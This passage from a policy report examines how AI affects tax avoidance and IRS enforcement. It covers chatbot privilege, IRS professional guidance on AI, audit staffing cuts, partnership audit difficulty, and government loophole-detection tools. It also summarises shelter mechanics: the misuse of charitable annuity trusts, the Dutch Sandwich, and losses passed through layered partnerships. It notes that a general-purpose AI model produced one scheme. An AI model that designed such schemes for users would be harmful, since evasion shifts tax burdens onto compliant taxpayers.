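3. The taxpayer relied on the adviser's judgment in good faith.

A chatbot is not a professional, so a taxpayer who relied on one would probably fail the first condition. The court took a similar view of filing software in *Lam* (2010), where it upheld the penalty against a couple who blamed their errors on TurboTax. Judges also consider how much effort a taxpayer made to get the tax right, so a court might still forgive an honest mistake, especially if the taxpayer had checked the chatbot's answer against official guidance.

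A client whose adviser has no tax qualification may get little more protection from a Hazel report than from a chatbot's answer. Altruist states that neither it nor Hazel provides tax advice, and InvestmentNews describes that advice as the human adviser's responsibility.

Chatbots also keep a record of what people ask. Conversations between clients and their lawyers are generally confidential. Federal law gives similar protection to tax advice from accountants and others authorised to practise before the IRS, but not in criminal matters or for written promotion of tax shelters. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, held in *United States v. Heppner* that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant could not reasonably expect the exchanges to stay confidential. Rakoff suggested that the result might have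 been different if a lawyer had told the defendant to use Claude.

*Heppner* was not a tax case and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally to someone who asked a chatbot for a tax shelter. A chat that begins with a request for a $500,000 loss would help the IRS argue that the transaction had no substantial purpose besides saving tax.

People who pay for advice can get better privacy protection. A client who works through a lawyer has a stronger claim to confidentiality, and Altruist's contracts forbid its AI suppliers from retaining customers' data. But the IRS can demand an adviser's own files, which can still contain the same evidence.

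### Do these tools find new loopholes?

The commercial tools described here mainly apply known rules. Hazel's scenarios cover ordinary events such as retirement and house sales, and research software retrieves and explains existing law. No maker has announced that a customer found a new loophole with its tool. The common trust fund scheme came from a general-purpose AI model.

The makers of planning software have good reasons to be cautious. If Hazel suggested the same aggressive scheme to clients of 1,600 firms, the IRS would receive many similar returns and might treat Altruist as a promoter. Customers would also be angry if the scheme failed. The maker of a general chatbot has much less control over what people ask, so a determined user can push the chatbot towards schemes that planning software would probably never suggest.

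Anyone can use a general-purpose AI model to look for tax loopholes, but a tax lawyer is much better placed than a salaried employee to judge and use the results.

To make its September planning feature more reliable, Altruist used dedicated programs instead of an AI model to calculate every figure. This should prevent many errors in a retirement projection or a Roth conversion. It would not help much with a new loophole, where the difficult question is whether a court would accept the legal argument.

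### What the IRS asks of tax professionals

On 24 June 2026 the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility, which disciplines tax practitioners, issued its first formal guidance on AI. The office explained how its existing standards, known as Circular 230, apply to generative AI. Thomson Reuters points out that the guidance created no new rules.

Practitioners must review everything an AI system writes, including the facts, citations and calculations, before it reaches a client or the IRS. They must understand the system's limits, and they may put client data only into secure systems that their firm has approved. Relying on an AI system's answer in written advice may be unreasonable if nobody can see how the system reached it. The IRS also said that qualified professionals must make the final decisions, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for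 tax practitioners*.

These duties make it harder for a practitioner to sell cheap, unchecked schemes. They also mean that an expert still has to spend time checking, which is already the most expensive part of the work.

The office also wants clients to share the savings from AI. *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros* (Gaetano, 2026) lists this among the office's main requests. According to the guidance, as quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments, savings from AI "should be passed on openly", and firms should credit clients with any reduction in cost. A practitioner who bills for hours that nobody worked may break the rule against unconscionable fees.

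The request is weaker than it sounds. Thomson Reuters describes passing on savings as a recommendation. Only an extreme fee is unconscionable, so a firm could keep much of what it saves without charging one. Circular 230 applies to "practitioners", a term that the IRS's *Drawing the Line* limits to people eligible to practise before the agency, such as lawyers and certified public accountants. Many investment advisers who use Hazel are neither.

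### Who keeps the time saved?

Whether a client gains from faster work depends first on how the adviser charges. Suppose a yearly tax review takes four hours, the adviser values each hour at $250, and AI cuts the work to one hour. The last row shows whether the client would gain from faster work on a shelter priced like BLIPS.

| How the professional charges | Client pays before AI | Client pays after AI | Who keeps the saving at first |
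|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour | $1,000 | $250 | Client |
| Fixed fee for the review | $1,000 | $1,000 | Professional |
| 1% a year of $1 million in assets | $10,000 | $10,000 | Professional |
| 7% of a $20 million tax loss | $1.4 million | $1.4 million | Sellers |

The IRS guidance applies most strongly to the first row, where charging for the four hours the work used to take would mean billing for work that nobody did. Hazel's customers typically charge a percentage of assets, as in the third row. A client who pays 1% of assets would pay the same fee even if the adviser no longer did most of the work by hand.

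Competition could change that. Basic tax planning is becoming a standard service, according to *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech*, so advisers can no longer use it to stand out. They may respond by offering more for the same fee, which could be worth more to clients than a price cut. If Harris is right and the usual fee falls from 1% to, say, 0.8%, a client with $1 million saves $2,000 a year. The retired couple would save $4,000 from a single Roth conversion that their adviser might otherwise have missed.

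Altruist is already doing well from the arrangement. Wenk told InvestmentNews in June 2026 that Altruist's assets and revenue were roughly 140% of plan. Altruist can earn more than Hazel's subscription fees, because advisers who like the software may also move their clients' investments to its custody business. Metodo Viral quotes two industry experts who expect 20% to 50% of Hazel's new firms to do so.

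Advisers have a stronger incentive to spend the time they save on more clients like their current ones than on people with less money. An adviser who saves three hours a year on each of 100 clients can take on 30 more, if each new client takes ten hours a year. At a fee of 1% of assets, 30 clients with $1 million each would pay $300,000 a year, while 30 with $50,000 each would pay $15,000.

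## Does enforcement reach the people who gain most?

A loophole pays only if the IRS fails to undo it in time, and the agency generally has three years after a return is filed to claim more tax. Computers can check a salary at almost no cost, but a chain of partnerships can take a skilled auditor years to work through. About a third of the IRS's revenue agents, who do this work, left between January 2025 and January 2026, according to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the agency's official watchdog.

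### What a computer can catch

Employers, banks and brokers tell the IRS what they have paid each person. The Automated Underreporter program compares those reports with tax returns, and if the figures differ, the IRS may send a letter proposing a correction. A nurse who leaves $600 of bank interest off her return could well receive one, even if no auditor had selected her return. The program brought in $3.9 billion in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). The IRS also conducts many audits by mail, which are cheap and usually cover one narrow issue, such as a claim for a tax credit.

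Matching fails when no outsider knows the right figure. A partnership itself calculates the share of profit or loss it reports for each partner. If it reports an artificial loss, the partner copies the loss onto a personal return and the two documents match. To find the problem, a revenue agent has to obtain the loan agreements and valuations and work out the purpose of each step of the transaction. The agent's conclusion may then have to withstand review by the IRS's appeals office and the Tax Court.

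### Fewer auditors, fewer complex audits

In August 2026 TIGTA published three years of enforcement figures, which Taxgirl sets out in detail.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue from collecting known debts | $69.8 billion | $82.1 billion | $81.8 billion |
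| Audits opened, people with income over $400,000 | 35,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 |
| Audits opened, partnerships | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |

By January 2026 the staff had shrunk again, to 17,517. The division that audits small businesses and self-employed people opened no new cases from March to September 2025 because it did not know what resources it would have, as The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* reports.

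The 35% fall in audit revenue is measured from an unusually good year. Compared with 2023, before most of the hiring, revenue was down by about 8%. The IRS still opened more audits of people with incomes over $400,000 than it had two years earlier.

Partnership audits fell by 76% over the two years. The layoffs cannot explain most of that drop, because about 86% of it came in fiscal 2024, while the IRS was still hiring. Extra money and staff did not quickly produce more audits of complicated businesses. TIGTA attributes the decline to a reorganisation, staff moves and training delays, as well as the later cuts.

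The remaining work has shifted towards simple cases. The extra tax that auditors proposed after in-person "field" audits fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025. The amount proposed after audits by post rose in 2025 from $6 billion to $7.7 billion.

IRS head Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency is using technology to target its audits more efficiently, according to Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*.

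Neither reply shows that the IRS is finding more shelters. In fiscal 2025, 87% of enforcement revenue came from collecting debts the agency already knew about, so total revenue can rise while audits shrink. The IRS restarted several automatic payment reminders in 2024, which helped collections. But reminders don't address underreporting on returns, which accounts for about 77% of the tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid on time.

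Auditors will probably become even scarcer. The IRS ran out of supplementary enforcement money at the end of 2025 and expects to spend 29% less on enforcement in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025. For 2027, a House committee has proposed cutting the regular enforcement budget from nearly $5 billion to $3.6 billion, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group.

The decline began long before 2025. Audit rates for millionaires fell about 84% between 2010 and 2020, according to *Senate Appropriators Should Reject IRS Cuts That Would Further Weaken Customer Service* by CBPP, a think tank that opposes the cuts.

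### Why partnerships are so hard to audit

Suppose an investor owns 10% of partnership A. A owns half of partnership B, and B owns a third of partnership C. C claims an artificial loss of $60 million, which passes up the chain:

C's loss: $60 million → B's share: $20 million → A's share: $10 million → investor's share: $1 million

The investor's return shows a $1 million loss from A, which has done nothing unusual. An auditor who starts with the investor has to trace the loss through three other tax returns, and one who starts with C still has to find out who benefited. Real structures can have many more layers and hundreds of thousands of partners.

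Until 2018, the IRS also had to apply any correction to each partner's own return. A 2015 law now generally lets it collect the tax from the partnership, although the partnership can still choose to pass the correction on to its partners.

TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) reports that the IRS audited 2.7% of the returns that partnerships with at least $10 million in assets filed for 2011, but less than 0.1% of those filed for 2023. These rates imply that audits fell from about 3,800 to fewer than 335, even as the number of returns rose from 140,577 to 334,686. The 2023 rate may still rise a little because the IRS had time left to open more audits, but the 2019 rate was also only 0.1%.

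#### Letters without audits

In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets contained discrepancies. It accepted 138 of the explanations and rejected 182, and the other 163 partnerships never replied. That left 71% of the discrepancies unexplained, yet the IRS audited none of these partnerships.

The IRS had planned for two agents to review each reply at the same time, but it was short of staff, so they worked one after the other. The returns dated from 2022, so the three-year limit would expire in 2025, and the IRS normally avoids starting an audit with less than a year left. In April 2024 managers gave up and moved the staff to other work, so partnerships that ignored the letter did as well as those that paid an accountant to answer it.

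#### A selection model that ran once

The IRS also built an AI model to pick out risky partnerships. Specialists identified types of transactions that often accompany underpaid tax, and the model used them to assess 282,884 returns for 2021. It flagged 1,617 of the largest. Staff looked more closely at 150 of those and chose 78 for audit, then added four related returns.

The IRS ran the model only once, partly because it lacked staff to handle more cases, so the selection left out 2,204 returns that arrived after February 2023. These were only 0.8% of the total, but many partnerships with unusual accounting years legally file late in the cycle. TIGTA warned that this gave large partnerships a way to avoid a layer of review. The IRS has agreed to run the selection several times a year.

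By the end of 2025 it had closed 36 of the 82 cases, 33 of them with no change to the return. That is a poor start for a system meant to spare honest businesses pointless audits. The final result may be better, because 43 cases were still open and an audit that finds nothing probably finishes sooner than one that leads to a dispute.

A "no change" result also does not prove that a return was correct, because the auditor may have missed the problem or run out of time. And the model may rate a return as no risk when it deserves an audit. GAO had recommended checking for this, and it reports that specialists have since reviewed a random sample of 51 returns that the model rated as no risk.

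Such failures are costly because successful partnership audits raise so much money. TIGTA cites research the IRS took part in, which found that audits of complex partnerships raised an average of $20 for every dollar spent, though the next audit could raise more or less. But the unit responsible for these businesses lost more than a fifth of its 1,079 employees during 2025.

### What another audit would bring in

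*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for individuals. It combines IRS records of the hours spent on each in-person audit with the agency's accounts, so the cost includes managers, buildings and computers. Auditors' wages for time spent on cases make up only 20% of the total.

Boning and colleagues concluded that restoring the audits the IRS had cut would raise about as much per case as its existing audits. The IRS cut its audits by 40% between tax years 2010 and 2014. If it had kept the most profitable cases and dropped the least productive ones, revenue per hour should have risen, but it stayed about the same. Extra audits would also cost less on average than existing ones, because about 27% of audit costs are fixed.

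| Taxpayer's income | Average cost of an audit | Revenue per dollar, existing audits | Revenue per dollar, extra audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $0.96 | $1.31 |
| Top 1% | $11,382 | $4.25 | $5.82 |
| Top 0.1% | $15,170 | $6.29 | $8.62 |

Auditing someone in the top 0.1% costs nearly three times as much as auditing someone in the bottom half, but raises far more than three times as much money.

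People also pay more tax in the years after an audit. Boning and colleagues measured this by following people the IRS had audited at random, and similar people it had not audited, for 14 years. The later payments were worth 3.2 times the revenue from the audit itself. When these payments are included, a dollar spent on extra audits returns just over $5 in the bottom half by income and nearly $13 between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The return would be $36 for the top 0.1% if the same multiple held, but the sample was too small to measure the multiple for that group.

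These results do not cover partnerships or audits by post, and the tax returns are more than a decade old. By contrast, *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) simulated an IRS that chose the audits that raised the most revenue per dollar spent, and it ended up auditing almost only people with lower incomes. Audits of people in the top tenth by income cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. This gap suggests that cheap audits by post account for much of the difference from Boning's figures. In the simulation, a larger budget raised more revenue and shifted audits toward people with higher incomes.

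*Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) objects on theoretical grounds that differences in revenue per audit do not prove the IRS is choosing the wrong people, because audits also change the behaviour of people who are never audited. A few audits of low earners might deter millions of others from cheating. This weakens the case for moving audits from one group to another, but complex audits of high earners remain just as profitable.

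### How much do audits miss at the top?

The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers to measure how much they misreport, whether deliberately or by mistake. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) uses 105,167 of these audits from 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people failed to report 4% to 5% of their income across most of the distribution, but less than 1% among the richest 0.01%.

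DeBacker and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2020. It could mean that the very rich are unusually honest. Guyton and colleagues argue instead that the auditors could not see what the rich were hiding, and they give two pieces of evidence.

Between 2009 and 2012, special IRS programmes led people to admit to hidden offshore accounts. The richest Americans were heavily over-represented among them, yet random audits had rarely uncovered such accounts. A separate set of random audits covered S corporations, the private companies that KPMG had targeted with SC2. Auditors examined the companies' own books and found that about 20% of net income was unreported. That was five times the rate for this kind of income in audits of individuals, where the auditor usually accepted the company's figures. Up to half of the taxable income of the richest 0.01% comes from such private businesses.

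On the random audits alone, the top 1% account for 11.4% of all unreported income. Adding estimates for offshore accounts and private businesses raises their share to between 20% and 44%. The range is wide because the researchers had to assume how much hidden income the audits missed. Their earlier version, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021), gave a single headline figure, a 50% increase in the top 1%'s unreported income. The evidence that audits miss a lot of income at the top is much stronger than the evidence for any particular amount.

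"Evasion" in these figures includes honest mistakes and positions that taxpayers would defend as legal, because the researchers generally accepted the auditor's view. Some of it is therefore failed tax avoidance. The figures exclude schemes that would hold up in court, however much they cost the Treasury.

The researchers explain that concealment also has a break-even size. Hiding income behind a partnership or an offshore company has a fixed cost that is worth paying only when the amount hidden is large enough, so the best-hidden income belongs mostly to the rich.

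Leaked bank data suggest that random audits miss much of the tax evasion by the richest households. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019) matched leaked customer lists from offshore financial institutions to official wealth records in Scandinavia. It estimated that the richest 0.01% of households evaded about 25% of the taxes they owed, while random audits there detected evasion of less than 5% of taxes owed at every level of wealth. The leaks covered only a few institutions, so the 25% estimate depends on other offshore customers being similar.

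Both studies describe a period when a foreign bank account was fairly safe from detection. Since 2014 the IRS has received reports on Americans' foreign accounts, so it can now check some of this income by matching the reports to tax returns. It gets no comparable outside report on what happens inside a partnership. Guyton and colleagues estimate that in about 2007 private businesses already contributed perhaps twice as much to the tax gap as offshore accounts. Such businesses have grown since then, while audits of them have fallen.

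### Britain's wealthy-taxpayer teams

HMRC has specialist teams for wealthy people, whom it broadly defines as those with an income above £200,000 or assets above £2 million. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reviewed the teams' work in *Collecting the right tax from wealthy individuals* (2025). It counted about 850,000 wealthy taxpayers in 2023–24. HMRC's compliance work on them yielded £5.2 billion that year, up from £2.2 billion in 2019–20.

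The increase suggests that a tax agency can collect more tax from wealthy people when it focuses on them. HMRC estimated that the tax still missing from this group was only £1.9 billion in 2022–23, but the auditors pointed out that such a rapid rise in yield could mean the wealthy had been underpaying by much more than previously thought.

The British total is not comparable with the $6.5 billion the IRS raised from audits, because HMRC's measure of yield includes estimates of losses it prevented and tax it expects to receive later, as well as cash. But the amounts the two agencies report from the people most likely to use complex schemes have moved in opposite directions.

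### When aggressive schemes multiply

If AI makes schemes cheaper to design, more people will use them, and the same number of auditors will have to divide their time among more cases. Suppose a tax agency has 50 auditors who can each finish four complex cases a year. Suppose also that they know which returns to examine and always win.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers using a scheme | 1,000 | 5,000 |
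| Audits | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of losing the saving | 20% | 4% |
| Tax avoided, at $370,000 each | $370 million | $1.85 billion |
| Tax and 20% penalties recovered | $89 million | $89 million |
| Net loss to the government | $281 million | $1.76 billion |

With five times as many schemes, the government loses more than six times as much money. In the break-even model, a top-rate user keeps about 33 cents of each sheltered dollar instead of 26. If a scheme costs $150,000 to implement, the break-even size falls from $574,000 to about $451,000. This brings in even more users, which lowers the odds of an audit again. If a third of the auditors also leave, the chance of losing falls to about 2.7%.

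The nurse who forgot to report her bank interest gets no such benefit. A computer can check every return against bank reports, however many returns there are, so her chance of getting a letter stays the same.

The example assumes that each scheme needs its own audit. If all 5,000 people bought the same product, the IRS could trace them through the seller's customer list, as it did with Son of BOSS. That would not work if AI designed a different scheme for each client. But many of those schemes would probably share an underlying method, and the IRS could still deal with them as a group if it recognised the method.

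The agency could also concentrate on the largest cases. If 200 of the 5,000 users accounted for most of the money, auditing those 200 would recover far more than $89 million, and mostly smaller users would escape. That would spread the gains from AI more widely, though not in a way any government would want. But the agency would first have to recognise the largest schemes, and the IRS's attempt to do this for partnerships has so far led mostly to audits that changed nothing. The largest cases also take the longest, so 50 auditors might finish far fewer than 200.

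The agency in the example could restore the original odds by hiring, but it would need 250 auditors instead of 50. The new auditors would take years to become useful because, as CBPP points out, complex audits depend on specialised expertise that an agency rebuilds slowly after experienced staff leave.

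## Can governments find and close loopholes first?

Governments write the tax rules, so they can search a new rule for loopholes and fix any they find before anyone else reads it. No tax agency is publicly known to do this. Courts have also slowed the United States' action against schemes it already knows about by adding steps to the process.

### Checking a rule before it takes effect

In *Peracchi* (1998), a federal appeals court decided how to treat a promissory note that a taxpayer had given to his own company. The judges ruled for him. They lacked the expertise and staff to fully examine whether they had accidentally approved a new tax shelter, so they spent only two paragraphs on the question.

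*Shelter Check* proposed in 2022 to use software to find tax loopholes in legal drafts. A judge's clerk would upload a draft opinion, and the software would look for ways taxpayers could combine it with existing law to save tax. If the software found one, the judge could narrow the opinion. Congressional staff could do the same with a bill, and the IRS with a draft regulation or ruling.

Checking one new rule is much cheaper than the $1.6 billion search of all tax law estimated earlier. At the same price per comparison, checking it against each of 100,000 existing statutes, rulings and cases would cost $32,000. Private firms can run the same search as soon as a draft is public, but only the government can change the draft.

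The $32,000 covers only a search for loopholes that combine the new rule with one existing rule. Adding a second existing rule brings the number of combinations to about five billion, as many as in the full search. Someone also has to review the results. The researchers would rather have software flag too many schemes than miss some, because tax lawyers are good at rejecting bad schemes but poor at foreseeing new ones. If the software flagged one comparison in a thousand, a lawyer would have 100 possible schemes to read. At two hours each, reviewing them would take five weeks for a single provision. By comparison, Congress passed the entire 2017 tax law about seven weeks after its sponsors introduced the bill.

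Governments also need to check rules that seem to hurt taxpayers. Checking the 1974 ruling that PwC later used to bring home foreign cash might have shown how it interacted with the tax on foreign subsidiaries' American investments. The IRS could then have limited the ruling to companies that paid only with their own shares. When Congress created the Roth IRA in 1997, it could have barred these accounts from owning export companies. Both examples rely on hindsight, because the researchers already knew which two rules to combine.

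### What the government has and what it lacks

The IRS has taxpayers' returns as well as the power to change the law. In 2021 it was receiving about 261 million returns a year, along with 4.6 billion reports from employers, banks and others. If a search of the law turned up a plausible scheme, the agency could look for signs of it in those returns, which no accounting firm could do. It could then revoke a ruling, amend a regulation, require taxpayers to disclose that they used the scheme, or ask Congress for a new law.

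The government can't match private pay. Most federal lawyers' salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year. A tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour can bill that much in 200 hours. The government also can't always get political agreement to close a loophole. Congress took six years to restrict the conservation easement deals after the IRS formally condemned them.

The Treasury has shown little interest in measuring what its own rules cost. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) examined four major regulations. In three of them, officials had chosen versions that let more taxpayers claim a benefit and had not estimated the lost revenue. The Treasury replied that revenue does not guide these choices, because regulations follow the text and purpose of the law. One expert who spoke to GAO worried that the risk of lawsuits also pushes officials toward generous rules, since generally only people whom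 a tax rule hurts can sue over it. Looking for unexpected revenue losses would be a considerable change for the Treasury, given that it did not estimate the expected losses from these three regulations.

### A French prototype that rediscovered the Double Irish

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a small working version of a loophole search. They tested it on the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, which multinational companies used from about 2000 to 2020. It works as follows:

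1. People rewrite the relevant laws in Prolog, a programming language made up of logical rules. One rule might grant a tax reduction to a holding company that is based in Ireland but managed from elsewhere. Each rule carries a label showing which law it came from.
2. The user describes a starting point. In the test, an American company owns a patent that can earn $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. Bermuda is available as a tax haven with no customers.
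3. The program tries sequences of three moves. The company can set up a subsidiary, license the patent to another company in the group, or transfer the patent once.
4. For each sequence, the program works out the tax in every country, always taking the largest reduction the rules allow, and subtracts the cost of setting up the structure. It explores widely at first and then concentrates on the most profitable sequences.
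5. It ranks all the plans that earn money in all four countries. The underlying business is the same in each, so profits after tax ought to be nearly equal. A sharp drop in the ranking suggests that the plans above it use a loophole.
6. It counts which laws the most profitable plans rely on, and a second program looks for a structure that they share.

In the test, the most profitable plans used each of two Dutch provisions almost three times on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups of plans. The most profitable plans shared a structure known as the Dutch Sandwich, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the rest of the corporate group.

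The prototype lets the owner of a patent charge 90% of what the user earns from it. The German subsidiary therefore pays $270 million of its $300 million to the Dutch company, which passes $243 million to the Irish one. Germany can tax only the remaining $30 million. At a rate of 30%, its revenue falls from $90 million to $9 million.

The program rediscovered a loophole the researchers already knew, and its task was easy in some respects. The researchers chose the small set of laws that creates the loophole, and they assumed fixed revenues and a single owner for every company. But the program had no description of the loophole to search for, and its method of comparing economically identical plans would work on other laws.

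The main obstacle is the first step, translating the law into formal rules. When Fratrič and colleagues tried to have language models do this, even the larger models made too many mistakes. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones write much better code, so translation has probably become easier.

A rough estimate suggests that a government could afford to translate at least part of American tax law by hand, though *Shelter Check* calls translating all of it prohibitively expensive. The tax code and the Treasury's regulations contain about 13 million words. If a lawyer and a programmer together can translate and test 500 words a day, the job would take 238 person-years and cost about $48 million at $200,000 per person-year. The pace is a guess, and the total leaves out more than 50,000 court decisions and the cost of keeping up with new law. Many passages also have several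 defensible readings, and a program would need a version of each, since loopholes often depend on a reading that officials did not have in mind.

### What tax agencies use AI for

The IRS had 126 uses for AI in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 59 were meant to make internal work more efficient, 43 to find fraud and unpaid tax, and 24 to help taxpayers. In a typical enforcement project, a model gives each return a risk score and an official decides whether to open an audit. Other projects answer taxpayers' questions or translate 60-year-old computer code.

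None of the projects GAO describes searches tax law for loopholes. The IRS might have one that is not public, because 65 of the 126 projects are too sensitive to report or exempt as research, and the agency's list leaves out some tools. IRS researchers also have all 36 test schemes from the Shelter Check project, which suggests some interest in finding loopholes.

The known projects look for patterns in tax returns, so they can find a scheme only after people have used it. They also depend on audits, and officials told GAO that if the IRS does fewer, it will have fewer results to train its models on, especially after a change in the law. The IRS's research unit lost 63 people who worked on AI in early 2025, and another team stopped or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects.

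IRS leaders still want more AI. Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reports that the IRS cut over a quarter of its staff in 2025 and that more than 4,000 hires in 2026 had barely changed its headcount. By September the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports that TIGTA found the same month that the IRS kept inconsistent records of its data-quality checks on high-impact models.

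Other countries mostly use AI for similar work. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* cites a survey conducted with an association of Commonwealth tax agencies, in which 80% had deployed AI or were close to doing so by the end of 2025. Its examples include choosing whom to audit, checking invoices and answering questions.

In Italy, researchers found that replacing the least productive tenth of tax audits with an algorithm's choices would raise the evasion detected by 38%. Results were worse in Senegal, where the tax agency compared audits chosen by an algorithm with audits chosen by its inspectors. The inspectors' choices uncovered more evasion, and officials were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out full audits when the algorithm had chosen them. A list of loopholes is also of little use unless officials have the time and inclination to act on it.

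### Making people report their schemes

Since governments don't search for schemes themselves, they rely on taxpayers and advisers to report them. American rules cover five kinds of "reportable" transaction:

- listed transactions
- "transactions of interest", which the IRS suspects but has not yet condemned
- strategies that an adviser asks the client to keep confidential
- strategies with a fee that depends on the tax saving holding up
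- very large losses, generally $2 million or more in a year for an individual

The client and the adviser report separately. An adviser who fails to report a listed transaction owes $200,000 or half the fees, whichever is more. For other reportable transactions the penalty is only $50,000, so a firm that weighs penalties against fees, as KPMG did in 1998, might still decide not to report.

Britain's system, DOTAS (Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes), began in 2004. A promoter generally has five working days to tell HMRC about a scheme that has certain "hallmarks", such as a premium fee or standardised documents. Large businesses that design their own schemes must also report them. Early warning did little good when HMRC was slow to act, as the contractor loan schemes showed. Since 2014 HMRC has been able to demand the disputed tax from users of disclosed schemes before a court rules, so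 they no longer keep the money during the dispute.

The European Union's version, DAC6, covers cross-border arrangements but not purely domestic ones. Advisers generally have 30 days to report an arrangement that has any of the listed hallmarks, some of which count only if saving tax was a main benefit. Member states then share the reports automatically. If no adviser was involved, the taxpayer must report, which is useful against a company that designs its own scheme with AI.

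*Shelter Check* proposes a sixth category of transactions that must be reported to the IRS, covering strategies found with AI tools that aren't sold to the public. This would leave out strategies found with ordinary chatbots, and the IRS would have trouble proving how someone found an idea. The existing test for large losses avoids the second problem because it depends only on what appears on the tax return. But if AI helps 1,000 people each claim a $200,000 loss in a slightly different way, they all fall well below the $2 million threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch them, but also many people with real losses, and the IRS would have to sort through all the reports.

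### Why listing a scheme takes longer now

The IRS used to list a transaction by publishing a notice, as it did with Son of BOSS shelters. In *CIC Services* (2021), a tax adviser argued that the IRS should have asked for public comments before issuing a reporting notice, and the Supreme Court let the adviser challenge the notice without first breaking it and paying a penalty. In 2022 an appeals court threw out a different listing in *Mann Construction* because the IRS had not asked for comments, and the Tax Court rejected the notice that had listed conservation easement deals. The IRS now proposes a regulation, collects and responds to comments, and then issues a final version. It relisted the easement deals in October 2024.

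The latest listing took effect on 9 July 2026 and covers a misuse of charitable remainder annuity trusts. These trusts make fixed payments to a person for a period and leave the remainder to charity. *IRS Final Rules Identify Certain CRATs as ‘Listed Transactions’* (Bramwell, 2026) describes how the scheme uses such a trust to eliminate a taxable capital gain.

Suppose a woman puts a business worth $1 million, which cost her $200,000, into such a trust. The trust sells it without paying tax and buys an annuity that pays her $110,000 a year for ten years. The law treats these payments as coming first from the trust's income and gains, so over the years she should be taxed on $100,000 of interest and the $800,000 gain. Under the scheme, she reports only the interest, $10,000 a year. At a 23.8% rate, the missing gain saves her $190,400. (The example leaves out the charity's share.)

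The Treasury proposed the listing in March 2024 and adopted it unchanged more than two years later. During the delay, the IRS ran out of time to pursue some users. It generally has three years to assess more tax, so someone who filed a return using the scheme in April 2023 was generally safe by April 2026, three months before the listing took effect. A notice in March 2024 would have forced her to report herself while the IRS still had two years to act. The IRS gets six years if a taxpayer leaves out more than a quarter of her income, which would catch some of the largest cases.

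| Scheme | Earliest known use | Main government action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIPS | 1999 | Listed by notice, September 2000 | About 1 year |
| PwC's method for foreign cash | 2000 | IRS revoked the 1974 ruling, January 2006 | About 5 years |
| Conservation easement deals | 2010 | Listed by notice, December 2016; restricted by Congress, December 2022 | 7 and 13 years |
| Charitable annuity trusts | 2015 | Listed by regulation, July 2026 | About 11 years |

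The first known uses come from later court cases, investigations or the IRS's own notices, so the true delays may be longer. Listing a scheme also doesn't determine whether it is legal. The IRS maintained that the annuity trust scheme had never been legal, and it had already won in court against farmers who had used one in 2015.

Public comment accounts for only a little over two of the eleven years in that case. Most of the time passed before the Treasury proposed anything, so finding schemes sooner would have helped more than listing them faster. The comment stage will still slow the Treasury down if it decides to list the tax-aware funds it described in September 2026 as possibly abusive.

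#### When AI writes the comments

The IRS must consider every distinct point the public raises before it finishes a regulation. A 2023 proposal on reporting digital asset sales drew 44,821 comments, and some commenters said they had used AI. One person working full time would need nearly two years to read them all at five minutes each.

The IRS has software that groups identical or nearly identical comments, though officials recalled using it for only about five regulations. It is less useful for comments written with AI, which can word the same point differently for every sender. Officials told GAO they had no way to identify such comments and no AI tool to analyse them. GAO recommended a policy for handling mass and AI-assisted comments. The Treasury disagreed, saying its existing guidelines were deliberately flexible and reflected long experience.

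The Treasury has some reason to think it can handle a flood of comments. Officials said that the comments on the digital asset rule did not delay it much because they had enough staff at the time. AI can also help read comments, and GAO used a language model to summarise public suggestions for new tax guidance. But IRS lawyers have yet to settle whether using AI this way would satisfy the law. A promoter who earns $1 million a month from a scheme would have good reason to send the IRS thousands of different objections to a proposed listing, though there is no evidence that any promoter has done this.

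### How far the comparison with software goes

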